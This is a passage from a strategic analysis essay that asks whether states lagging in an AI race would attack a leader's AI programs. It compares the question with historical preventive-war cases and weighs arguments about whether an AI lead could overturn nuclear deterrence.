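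So an attack would most likely delay the leader's program. Delaying a nuclear program often leaves the attacker facing the same danger a few years later, but delay can be much more valuable in an AI race. If the leader is six months ahead and the attack sets all its companies back six months, the laggard catches up and may no longer fear domination. This is the best reason to think that a laggard could gain more from a limited strike than past attacks on nuclear programs suggest.

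But the leader can respond in kind. If it destroys enough of the laggard's data centers to set that program back six months as well, the original gap returns and both countries have lost time. The laggard would make a lasting gain only if it could do more damage than it suffered, for instance because its program was better hidden or the leader was afraid to escalate. This mutual vulnerability might still slow both sides, which is what MAIM's supporters want, but it does not give the laggard a good reason to attack first.

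### Knowing when to attack

States that attack nuclear programs often wait until late in the program's development. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state building a bomb while another monitors it imperfectly and attacks only when success seems imminent. The paper finds that a program's real progress and intelligence services' beliefs about it explain most outcomes in the historical record. Surprise successes and mistaken wars can both occur.

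If AI rivals behave in the same way, we should expect a long period without attacks even in a race that ends in one. But waiting makes an attack less likely to work. According to Horschig, the most successful attacks on nuclear programs came well before the danger was imminent, when governments are less willing to attack.

It also has to recognize when that moment arrives. This can be difficult even with nuclear programs, which need distinctive materials and large plants. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. That was after more than a year of intense attention from several governments.

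AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that AI will be harder to watch, for four reasons:

- Chips, computing capacity and data centers are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can bring progress that none of these reveal.
- A breakthrough may come too quickly for a rival to notice it and respond.
- Many companies, each with several sites, are working on frontier AI.
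- Spying on a program can itself cause a crisis, particularly since the same spies could steal the technology.

The essay's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek said better algorithms had helped it build R1 with much less computing power than American companies used, and the model surprised senior American officials. An intelligence service that counted only chips could have missed R1. But a model nearly catching up with the leaders does not show that a rival could reach superintelligence without large data centers.

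Observation can fail in both directions. A false negative means missing a real breakthrough. A false positive could occur if, say, American analysts saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and took it for a race to superintelligence. A small calculation shows how such errors affect the decision to attack. Suppose a laggard thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the leader is on the verge of dominance. Its intelligence service would raise the alarm in 80 percent of real cases and, by mistake, in 20 percent of the others. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is

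(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

In the earlier example, a laggard whose attack would work half the time should start a war only if the probability that the leader is on the verge of dominance is above 40 percent, while a deniable cyberattack is worthwhile above 8 percent. This alarm would therefore lead to sabotage but not to war, and about seven in ten such acts of sabotage would hit a leader that was not on the verge of dominance. Without an alarm, the probability would fall to about 3 percent and the laggard would do nothing.

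Suppose better spying cuts the rate of false alarms from 20 percent to 5 percent. The chance of an alarm then falls from 26 percent to 12.5 percent, but the danger after an alarm is 64 percent likely to be real, which is enough to justify a war. Better observation would make alarms rarer and more reliable, but it would also make a laggard confident enough to respond to one with more destructive means, in this example war instead of sabotage.

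Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think that a recursion (fully automated AI research) would be a recognizable point to act, and that states could build inspection systems to make such signs clearer. This is a reasonable defense of their policy, but the difficulty remains when forecasting what states will do, because a laggard would have to judge, before any inspection system existed, whether the recursion had begun.

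A recursion could be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. American companies already use AI for a large share of their research, so they would only be automating the rest, inside the same data centers. To detect this, a rival would probably need access to internal records or to an employee. Nuclear programs, by contrast, eventually need enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a weapon, which inspectors can measure if a government lets them in.

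Better monitoring might have another drawback, since Bas and Coe find that it can encourage nuclear proliferation instead of reducing it. One plausible reason is that a rival confident of detecting the final step toward a bomb can tolerate the earlier ones. An AI leader might likewise feel freer to move closer to superintelligence if it knew its rival was watching closely and would not panic.

### Deniable attacks

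An attacker risks less when others are unsure who carried out the attack. Wildeford and Delaney think AI could increase this doubt by imitating the methods of another country's hackers. They consider this a weakness in MAIM, since nuclear deterrence relies on knowing whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because it is meant to make the leader in AI expect its project to fail, and the leader can expect that without knowing who will be responsible.

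They are right about this simple form of deterrence, but attribution matters more for the system they recommend. They want states to use increasingly severe sabotage to show rising discomfort and a readiness to go further. An anonymous attack conveys very little, and a leader might even mistake it for a technical fault. To send a clear message, the saboteur has to identify itself, at least privately, and then loses much of the protection that made sabotage less risky.

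Complete deniability may be unrealistic. If sabotage crippled the leading American AI project during a race with China, the United States would suspect China even without technical proof. That suspicion could be wrong, since Russia might have more to gain from an attack that the United States blamed on China. Horschig describes a similar danger in the Middle East, where Iran could blame Israel for the work of independent hackers. Uncertainty about who is responsible therefore gives a state less to fear from committing sabotage, while increasing the risk to everyone else.

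On balance, the nuclear record gives much more reason to expect covert action against an AI program than open attack. States have repeatedly sabotaged rivals with few penalties, and at least one of the targets was probably nuclear-armed. There is no known case of a weaker nuclear power openly attacking a stronger one's program in peacetime. The main doubt is whether the state leading in AI would treat serious damage to its AI industry as leniently as other governments have treated the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program.

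### Data centers struck in wartime

Iran's bombing of Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026 could be seen as the first attack on a rival's AI infrastructure, but it may have had nothing to do with who would lead in AI ten years later. It came within days of the start of Iran's war with the United States, and a country at war has many other reasons to bomb a data center, such as disrupting the enemy's communications, damaging an American company, or putting pressure on the states that host it.

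Some attacks on nuclear sites have had aims other than stopping a weapons program. Fuhrmann says that Iraq's raids on the Iranian nuclear power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s damaged the plant as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Someone who knew only the target could easily mistake the raids for an attempt to stop an Iranian bomb. An American strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 was meant to punish Baghdad for obstructing inspectors, although it also set back part of the nuclear program.

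Inferring a preventive motive from a wartime strike requires evidence that fear of future AI affected the choice of target. For example, an attacker might pass over more useful military targets to hit a center that trained advanced models, or its leaders' records might discuss the AI race. A strike outside any war would be much stronger evidence, because the attacker would be accepting all the political and military consequences just to hit that target.

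Yet wartime strikes matter for the safety of AI programs even when the motive is not preventive. In 1977 Israel suggested a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear facilities to Iran, but Iran was not interested. Three years later, days after Iraq invaded, Iranian aircraft attacked Osirak on their way home from another bombing raid. The war had already brought most of the consequences that an attack might have had earlier, so striking one more target added little risk.

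The same could happen to a laggard that had decided against starting a war over AI. If China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, either might attack the other's leading AI projects because it would have much less to lose. Nuclear retaliation would still be a reason for caution, but the attacker would no longer have to worry about starting a war. An estimate of the danger to an AI program should therefore include the chance of a war that begins for some other reason.

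## Past leads that looked irreversible

Some analysts set aside the low base rate of preventive war because they think earlier power shifts were survivable, which gave states less reason to fight over them. Some past governments did not believe the shift they faced was survivable, so their decisions can be used to test this argument.

The test has to separate a laggard's decision about whether to attack from a leader's. MAIM is a forecast that a laggard will attack to stop a rival's lead, but Burdette and Demelash think a leader is more likely to attack to keep its own. The best-known cases include both kinds of decision.

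| State | Position | What it expected to lose | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Leading land power, in decline | Its chance of winning a war after about 1917 | Accepted the risk of a general war |
| Japan, 1941 | Laggard | Its oil supply, naval position and empire | Attacked the United States, Britain and the Netherlands |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Laggard | Influence over the postwar settlement | Built its own bomb |
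| United States, 1945–50 | Leader | Its atomic monopoly, then its safety from atomic attack | Debated preventive war and declined |
| United States, 1962 | Leader | Part of its nuclear advantage | Blockaded Cuba |

### Germany in 1914

The Russian army was due to reach its full peacetime strength of 2.2 million men in 1917. According to Fritz Fischer's *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, this growth and France's rearmament had badly shaken German confidence, and preventive war was becoming more attractive, especially to officers. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, thought that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. Around the beginning of June 1914, he asked the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring on a preventive war as soon as possible, but Jagow refused.

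Later that month an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia. In early July the Kaiser, the chancellor and the army's leaders expected Russia to stay out if Austria moved quickly. They were therefore risking a European war, at a time when their generals thought an early war better than a late one. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". The generals had told the government that Germany could still fight without losing, but not in two years' time.

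Germany also made little use of a peaceful option, which was to spend more on its military. Its military budget was only about 3.5 percent of national income, and the historian Niall Ferguson argues that it could have afforded much more but that domestic politics prevented this. If so, Germany could have reversed part of the decline that frightened its generals. A government can treat a shift as unstoppable because reversing it is politically difficult.

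In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagree about what the preventive motive explains. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks it clearly influenced German policy but finds similar thinking in France and Russia. Copeland replies that Germany wanted a continental war while it could still win one, whereas France and Russia mobilized because they thought war was only days away. Stephen Schuker doubts there was much of a threat to prevent, because German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Other historians, including Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, deny that Bethmann was thinking about preventive war at all.

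If Strachan and Otte are right, the case has little bearing on AI. If Schuker is right, the case is more worrying than the standard account suggests, because a government risked everything on a guess about what a rival might do one day. A state that is behind in AI would have to rely on the same kind of guess.

German leaders also refused earlier requests for preventive war. *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, from 1914-1918-online, says that Moltke's uncle, then chief of staff, asked for one in 1875 and 1887, and that Alfred von Schlieffen did so in 1905. By contrast, Ferguson's *Public Finance and National Security* (1994) says that in 1914 Moltke persuaded the Kaiser and the civilian leaders that Germany would soon be at the mercy of France and Russia. Counting only 1914 makes German fear seem far more likely to lead to war than counting all four years does. The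 earlier shifts in power were probably less alarming, but the generals who wanted to fight over them did not know that a worse one was coming.

### Japan in 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina. In response, the United States froze Japanese assets and ended oil sales, which cut off about 80 percent of Japan's oil. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the board that planned Japan's war economy, predicted collapse within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, thought the fleet had enough oil for only 18 months of war.

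Japan was also losing a naval race. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, reports Japanese projections that the fleet's tonnage would fall from 70 percent of the American total to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. These forecasts assumed no wartime losses and were based on building programs already under way, so they were much firmer than any forecast a lagging state could make about AI.

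Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, describes months of argument in Tokyo, during which Japanese leaders considered several alternatives to attacking the United States:

- **Meeting American demands.** This meant leaving China as well as Indochina. In October the prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, urged the war minister, Hideki Tojo, to give way for a time. Tojo refused, and Konoye resigned.
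- **Living without American trade.** Konoye, by then out of office, asked in late November why Japan could not do this and stay at peace. Tojo, who had succeeded him, answered that it would lead to "gradual impoverishment".
- **Attacking only British and Dutch colonies.** These had the oil Japan needed, but the navy was sure that the United States would join the war anyway and wanted to strike its fleet first.

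Morton thinks rejecting the last of these may have been Japan's greatest mistake. Many Americans opposed fighting for European colonies, and President Roosevelt might have struggled to get Congress to declare war.

Japanese leaders hoped to seize Southeast Asia, fortify the islands around it and inflict such heavy losses that Washington would settle. They did not expect to conquer the United States. Some doubted that even this limited plan would work. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence after that.

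Many historians have called Japan's decision irrational. Record disagrees and emphasizes pride and the threat of economic ruin, quoting the political scientist Scott Sagan's description of "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Both views can be partly right, because Japanese leaders reasoned consistently from what they valued but badly misjudged how Americans would react.

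Japan's experience in 1941 contradicts the claim that no government before AI has thought it faced permanent subordination. Nagano told a conference that September that Japan faced national ruin whether it fought or submitted. The historian Ian Kershaw, whom Record quotes, says Japanese leaders thought that without expansion Japan would lose its great-power status and become permanently subordinate to the United States. But correcting the claim helps those who expect laggards to attack, because Japan attacked a much stronger rival even though some of its own admirals thought the odds were poor.

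In the earlier inequality, a laggard with only a one in ten chance of winning never gains by fighting, even if it will lose everything later. That result assumes that the leader offers the whole stake for the present period to keep the peace, and the United States offered Japan nothing like that. If the leader offers nothing and the other figures stay the same, the laggard gains by fighting as long as the war would do it damage worth less than a tenth of the stake. A war with the United States was obviously going to do Japan more damage than that, so the missing concession explains only part of Japan's choice. The rest may be that many Japanese leaders thought defeat more honorable than submission, which the inequality leaves out. An estimate of what Chinese or Russian leaders would do has to allow for this possibility, although nothing in the Japanese case shows that they would feel the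 same way.

Unlike most declining states, Japan also faced an emergency that its rival had caused in large part deliberately and could have ended. Record thinks the oil embargo, which Washington meant as a deterrent, pushed Japanese leaders into the logic of preventive war. The AI equivalent would be a leading country cutting off a laggard's chips. The American restrictions on chip sales to China that began in 2022 are milder, since they slow China's future progress, whereas the embargo threatened to stop an economy and a navy that already depended on oil. A sudden and complete loss of advanced chips would be closer to Japan's situation in 1941, particularly if China believed that an AI race would be over within two years.

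### The Soviet Union without the bomb

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small Soviet atomic project into a crash program. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence the design of the bomb used on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The test came 20 months behind the Soviet schedule but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

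Stalin could have ordered an attack on Western Europe in these years, and American planners doubted they could defend it. But he had no good way to attack the American bomb program. Soviet aircraft could reach the United States only on one-way missions, and invading Europe would have left the American factories untouched and risked atomic attacks on Soviet cities. So Soviet restraint does not show what a state that is behind would do if it could destroy the leader's program. A state that is behind in AI can at least try to do so by cyberattack.

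The American monopoly did not look decisive either. Holloway finds that before 1950 neither side's military planners expected the atomic bomb to win a world war by itself. In 1949 an American committee concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Stalin also had reason to think he could end the monopoly within a few years. The Soviet Union therefore expected the large American lead to be temporary, and it concentrated on catching up.

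Japan in 1941 had no comparable hope. It could not match American shipyards, its oil was running out, and the United States was openly using its advantage to force a retreat. By contrast, Truman made no explicit atomic threats against the Soviet Union. Two cases cannot show which differences mattered most, but they suggest that a laggard is more dangerous when it sees no chance of catching up and is already under pressure. Theft of AI models would make the Soviet response of trying to catch up more attractive, but that response would be useless if an intelligence recursion let the leader pull away within months.

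Stalin did not attack, but he became more stubborn at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. American officials had hoped that their atomic monopoly would make the Soviet Union more willing to compromise, but Stalin feared that concessions would look like weakness and invite more pressure. A state that was behind in AI and had decided against an attack might still behave in ways that made a crisis more likely.

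### The United States with the bomb

The United States faced the opposite decision, whether to use force to preserve its lead. Bertrand Russell wanted to confront the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and Winston Churchill also saw a case for doing so. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that senior American officers and officials did too.

In December 1947 the board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended changing American ideas about "what constitutes acts of aggression", so that the United States could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post. In a speech that August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called on Americans to accept even "the price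 of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", but the government disowned the speech.

Anderson had argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America. Hendrycks and Khoja reason the same way when they claim that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. The American debate shows that a government can refuse to act on such reasoning even when officials find it persuasive.

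NSC 68, a policy paper that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, contains the fullest official answer to these proposals. It compares four options: continuing existing policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. The advisers rejected war for three main reasons:

1. Atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and its army could still occupy most of Europe and Asia.
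2. A surprise attack would be morally repugnant to many Americans, and even more so to people in allied countries.
3. Victory would leave the United States trying to build a peaceful order among nations that resented how the war had begun.

The advisers chose the build-up, even though they expected the American position to worsen. Official estimates put the Soviet stockpile at 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, and the advisers feared that by then the Soviet Union could launch a devastating surprise attack. The United States already had nearly 300 bombs in June 1950, and both countries built many more over the next few years. Washington let the Soviet Union acquire the means to retaliate, and the surprise attack that NSC 68 warned of did not come in 1954 or later. A government can therefore overestimate the danger of losing its lead.

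Historians dispute how close the United States came to preventive war against the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg wrote *A "Wasting Asset"*, an article on the shifting nuclear balance between 1949 and 1954. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, he thinks the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars believe. But *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, says that the idea never received a serious hearing, and that the main reason was probably moral aversion to starting a war. Gentile's evidence suggests that the military, at least, did take the idea seriously, but nobody has shown that Truman came close to ordering an attack. Truman later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", although Gentile warns that the memoirs project a later emphasis on deterrence back onto those years.

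Whether American restraint would carry over to AI depends on the reasons for it. If moral aversion was decisive, it might also hold back an American government that led in AI, whatever new weapons it had. If the main obstacle was that atomic bombing could not win the war, the precedent is less reassuring. Time magazine made this military argument in 1950, in *Background For War*, warning that Soviet leaders could abandon their ruined cities and rule from the capitals of Western Europe. A leader whose AI could disarm a rival quickly and with few deaths would not face that problem, and its attack might also seem less repugnant. NSC 68 lists both obstacles without ranking them, so it doesn't show which was decisive.

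The American nuclear monopoly is the best historical test of Burdette and Demelash's view that the leader is the likelier attacker, and the United States did not attack. But it did not know when the first Soviet bomb was only months away, so it never had to make a last-minute decision about whether to attack. An AI leader that could see its rival about to catch up would face a more urgent choice.

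NSC 68 rejected preventive war while the United States was ahead, but it also considered what might happen if the country fell behind. It predicted that if the Soviet Union controlled most of Europe and Asia and the United States was isolated, many Americans might come to favor a surprise attack as a desperate attempt to restore the balance, although the Soviet Union would probably strike first. This is an opinion about public feeling, and no president ever faced the choice, but it is a reason not to assume that American restraint in 1950 would have survived a severe decline.

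### Cuba in 1962

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent for risking nuclear war over a rival's decisive advantage. The crisis began in October 1962, when American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers considered diplomacy, a blockade, air strikes on the missiles and an invasion. The Joint Chiefs wanted air strikes, but Kennedy chose a blockade and kept the other military options in reserve. After 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

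Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that during the Cuban missile crisis the president put the odds of war at between one in three and even. But the Soviet missiles would not have given Moscow a decisive advantage. The United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviets had that could reach the United States, and the missiles in Cuba would only have narrowed that gap. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told colleagues that the missiles would hardly change the military balance, while the Joint Chiefs thought they would change it substantially. Kennedy later stressed that the balance would have appeared to change, and that appearances matter in politics.

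Nobody in Washington faced permanent domination, so the crisis is not an example of a state acting on that fear. But if an American president accepted such a high risk of war over a modest shift, nuclear weapons alone may not be enough to keep states cautious when a rival's AI seems to threaten far more.

The United States was also the leader in 1962, and Khrushchev was trying to catch up. A laggard considering an attack on American data centers would have much less military superiority than Kennedy had. Kennedy could also use force at sea and against sites in a small country, without attacking the Soviet homeland. The nearest equivalent for an AI laggard might be to intercept chip shipments or blockade Taiwan. Either would be a preventive attack, because it would use force to slow the leader, but it would give both governments more time to negotiate than a missile strike would.

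Negotiation worked partly because Khrushchev could reverse what he had done. Ships carried the missiles away, and American aircrews watched them leave. A state that had built a dangerous AI system could not easily prove that it had given the system up, since copies of the model might remain. A lagging state that copied Kennedy's first step might therefore find it harder to end the crisis as he did.

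### How much these cases can support

Only Japan and the Soviet Union were laggards in the relevant sense. Japan attacked and the Soviet Union did not, but that doesn't justify estimating a 50 percent rate of attack. Historians study 1914 and 1941 so closely because wars followed, and 1962 because one nearly did. Germany's decisions not to attack in 1875, 1887 and 1905 would be almost unknown outside specialist histories if it had stayed at peace in 1914.

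Evidence of what leaders believed is weaker than evidence of what they decided. If we infer from Germany's gamble that it thought its decline was irreversible, we cannot also use the gamble as evidence of what such a belief leads to. Bethmann made his admission during a war that was going badly, when he had reason to blame the generals. Nagano was arguing for a policy when he said that Japan faced ruin either way. Suzuki's forecast and the naval projections are better evidence because they date from before the final decision and rest on figures that other officials could check. They show that Japanese leaders expected a severe decline. It is less certain whether those leaders thought the decline would be permanent, and Konoye evidently believed that Japan could give way and recover.

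Germany and Japan both recovered from total defeat within a generation. The Russian army, the American fleet and the atomic bomb did not give any state the lasting control over all its rivals that some people expect from superintelligence. If AI could give a state that control, a government that was behind would have more to fear than officials did in 1914, 1941 or 1950. But those officials could count soldiers, ships and bombs, and estimate when the danger would come. A government behind in AI would have to accept a more extreme conclusion on less definite evidence, and it might not do so until an attack could no longer help.

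## Whether an AI lead would be decisive, and whether rivals would believe it

A lagging state's decision to attack depends on whether it expects a lead in AI to give its rival lasting control over it, and that expectation may be wrong. The state may start an unnecessary war out of a mistaken fear of domination, or lose its independence without fighting because it wrongly felt safe. The technical facts still matter to a forecast, because governments employ scientists and officers who study them and can tell their leaders when a fear is far-fetched.

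Most of the technical debate is about nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest explain that to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to below a disastrous level. Otherwise, it might be far richer and better armed than its rivals and still not dare to attack the ones with nuclear weapons.

### Why Fearon rejects the premise

Much of the case for expecting an attack rests on Fearon's model of the commitment problem, but Fearon doubts that AI will cause the kind of power shift that would prompt one. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with well-protected nuclear forces will still be able to destroy an attacker's cities, whatever AI the attacker has, even superintelligence.

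He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either country's. Before 1945, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power without another great power as an ally. Today its nuclear forces make it fairly secure against invasion. AI might make the leading country enormously rich, but the United States is already enormously richer than North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

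The leading state could escape this situation only by destroying a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, or by stopping nearly every weapon the rival launched. The first would mean finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them all together. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the operation's chance of success.

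The lack of testing matters so much because a small difference in reliability can determine whether a large strike is likely to succeed. Suppose a strike has to destroy 200 targets, and its chance of destroying each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 99 percent, the strike destroys all 200 only 13 percent of the time. If it is 99.9 percent, the strike succeeds 82 percent of the time. An attacker that cannot tell 99 percent from 99.9 percent therefore cannot tell whether its strike would probably succeed or probably end in catastrophe.

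A cyberattack on the rival's command networks would avoid some of these steps, but its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. The defender can also cut those networks off from the outside world and send orders using printed tables of random codes.

Missile defense is vulnerable in a different way, because a rival can evade or bypass it. Missiles can change course at random, and no computer can predict a random choice made in private. A rival could also add decoys, send an underwater drone into a harbor, or smuggle in a small bomb in advance, as criminals do with drugs. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

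Fearon also accepts that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. So his disagreement with people who expect an attack is mainly about what the technology could do, and much less about how a state facing such a threat would behave. Anyone who uses his theory to predict an attack on an AI program also has to answer his technical argument, which implies that the laggard's later chance of defending itself (p2 in the earlier inequality) stays well above zero.

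### Geist, Coates and the imperfect strike

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, gives a more technical reason for doubting that a disarming strike could work. An attacker has to combine data from satellites, sonar, radar and other sources to track hidden weapons, a task known as sensor fusion. According to Fearon, Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no AI could do this well enough, because the calculations would be too large for any possible computer. Karadeniz's review (2025) adds that Geist expects mobility, ambiguity and complicated terrain to keep protecting weapons from detection even as sensors improve. Geist also proposes "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to confuse an enemy about what is happening on the battlefield.

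A proof that a problem is intractable usually means that no program can solve every case of it efficiently, but an attacker needs to solve only the case it faces. A state that keeps its mobile launchers parked at known bases makes that case easy. Geist's argument therefore applies much more strongly to states that work at hiding their weapons than to states that could hide them but don't.

In a forthcoming manuscript that Patell and Guest cite, Coates also finds a decisive advantage unlikely on technical grounds, even for the only state with powerful AI. Three analysts reach similar conclusions, but Fearon draws on Geist for part of his argument, so the agreement between those two is weaker evidence than two independent analyses would be.

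In an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even a first strike that was 95 percent effective would leave the basic situation unchanged. If the victim had 600 warheads, for example, 30 would survive, and even a few could kill millions of people. Delaney likewise expects that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal, perhaps with tiny drones that jam the launchers, could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

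### What a smaller advantage could still take

A laggard could keep its independence and still lose a great deal. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A weaker state can win if it cares more. It will nearly always care more about its own survival than its rival cares about conquering it, but it is less certain to care more than its rival about a disputed island or a neighbor's allegiance.

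Fearon accepts that the first state to use advanced AI well on the battlefield might seize marginal territory or stop another state from seizing it. He also guesses that AI will favor defenders in conventional war, because attacking troops have to expose themselves when they move. If the United States led in AI and China believed both claims, Chinese leaders might conclude that they could never take Taiwan if they waited. They would then have a preventive motive for war even without fearing conquest, though their natural target would be Taiwan, not an American data center.

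Fearon's argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI lead would threaten China's existence, and so to doubt that China would accept very heavy losses to prevent it. But power shifts that threaten less than a state's existence have still contributed to wars, as the earlier cases show.

### Unknown methods and lost time

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can describe it clearly. Being hard to imagine doesn't make something improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They cite Deudney and Singh's comparison of superintelligence to a god, and suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

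The objection is a fair reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely one is. Gorillas would be right to fear humans, but that wouldn't justify concluding that humans could travel faster than light. Fearon looks for limits that would bind any intelligence, such as missing information. Some of his examples, including the private coin toss, are clearly of this kind. Others, such as the difficulty of finding a submarine, depend on present sensors and could change.

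A more specific reply is that the attacker need not be perfect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible for the first time since the late 1950s. A companion essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes the technical case by combining the two methods that Fearon mostly treats separately. The leading state first attacks missiles, submarines and mobile launchers, many of which stay in their garrisons in peacetime, and then uses large numbers of cheap interceptors against whatever the victim launches.

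Combining a first strike with missile defense makes a big difference. Against the 30 warheads that survive the 95 percent effective strike, a defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each one would let three through on average, and there is only a 4 percent chance that none would get through. If the defense has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is 74 percent. A government would have to be reckless to attack at those odds, but a 26 percent chance of being hit is far below the near-certainty of retaliation on which deterrence has rested. The calculation leaves out bombs that arrive by sea or are already in the country, and Fearon's best reply to Pimpale rests on these.

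The other main reply is that Fearon expects a threatened state to restore its deterrent by changing its forces, which can take a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines. Builders started on the first in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. A paper on international security from OpenAI describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast as before. Ten years later, sensing would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old rate. Sensors would then be about fifty years ahead of the level expected for the end of the submarines' service, and the last of the twelve submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

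*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the same point with an alternative history. If the United States had possessed fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been tempted to attack before the Soviets could diversify their forces, and the Soviets would have been tempted to strike first. In reality, progress was slow enough for each side to protect its forces in time. The essay predicts that AI will end this protection by improving itself and then automating weapons research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". He imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

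The strength of this reply depends on what each side has to build. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production lines and trained crews, which slows the leader as well as the laggard. A leader that wants to track every submarine and shoot down every missile needs huge amounts of new equipment, and its rival would probably see some of it being built. Several of the laggard's countermeasures need much less. It can simply order mobile launchers out of their garrisons, more submarines to sea and bombers into the air. Fearon repeats a suggestion that Russia and China could even put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies, though that would take longer.

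A lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to let a state disarm an attentive rival. That outcome is much harder to rule out if the leader stays ahead for years while AI speeds up manufacturing as well as research. The most dangerous time might be just before new defenses are ready. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading military power might feel pressure to strike first if it expected others to acquire effective missile defenses. By the same reasoning, a state that was behind and saw its rival building such defenses would have a last chance to use its own weapons as a threat.

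### What a frightened state has done

Russia has already faced a mild version of this problem. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defenses, and Russian leaders worried that American defenses might eventually weaken their deterrent. Russia did not attack the American missile defense program. Fearon says these worries appear to have contributed to new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a very fast, long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

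The case is some evidence that a nuclear power will first try to repair its deterrent when it is threatened. It is only a partial guide to AI, because American missile defenses improved slowly and never came close to stopping a full Russian attack. A state that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenseless within a year could not count on finishing a new torpedo in time.

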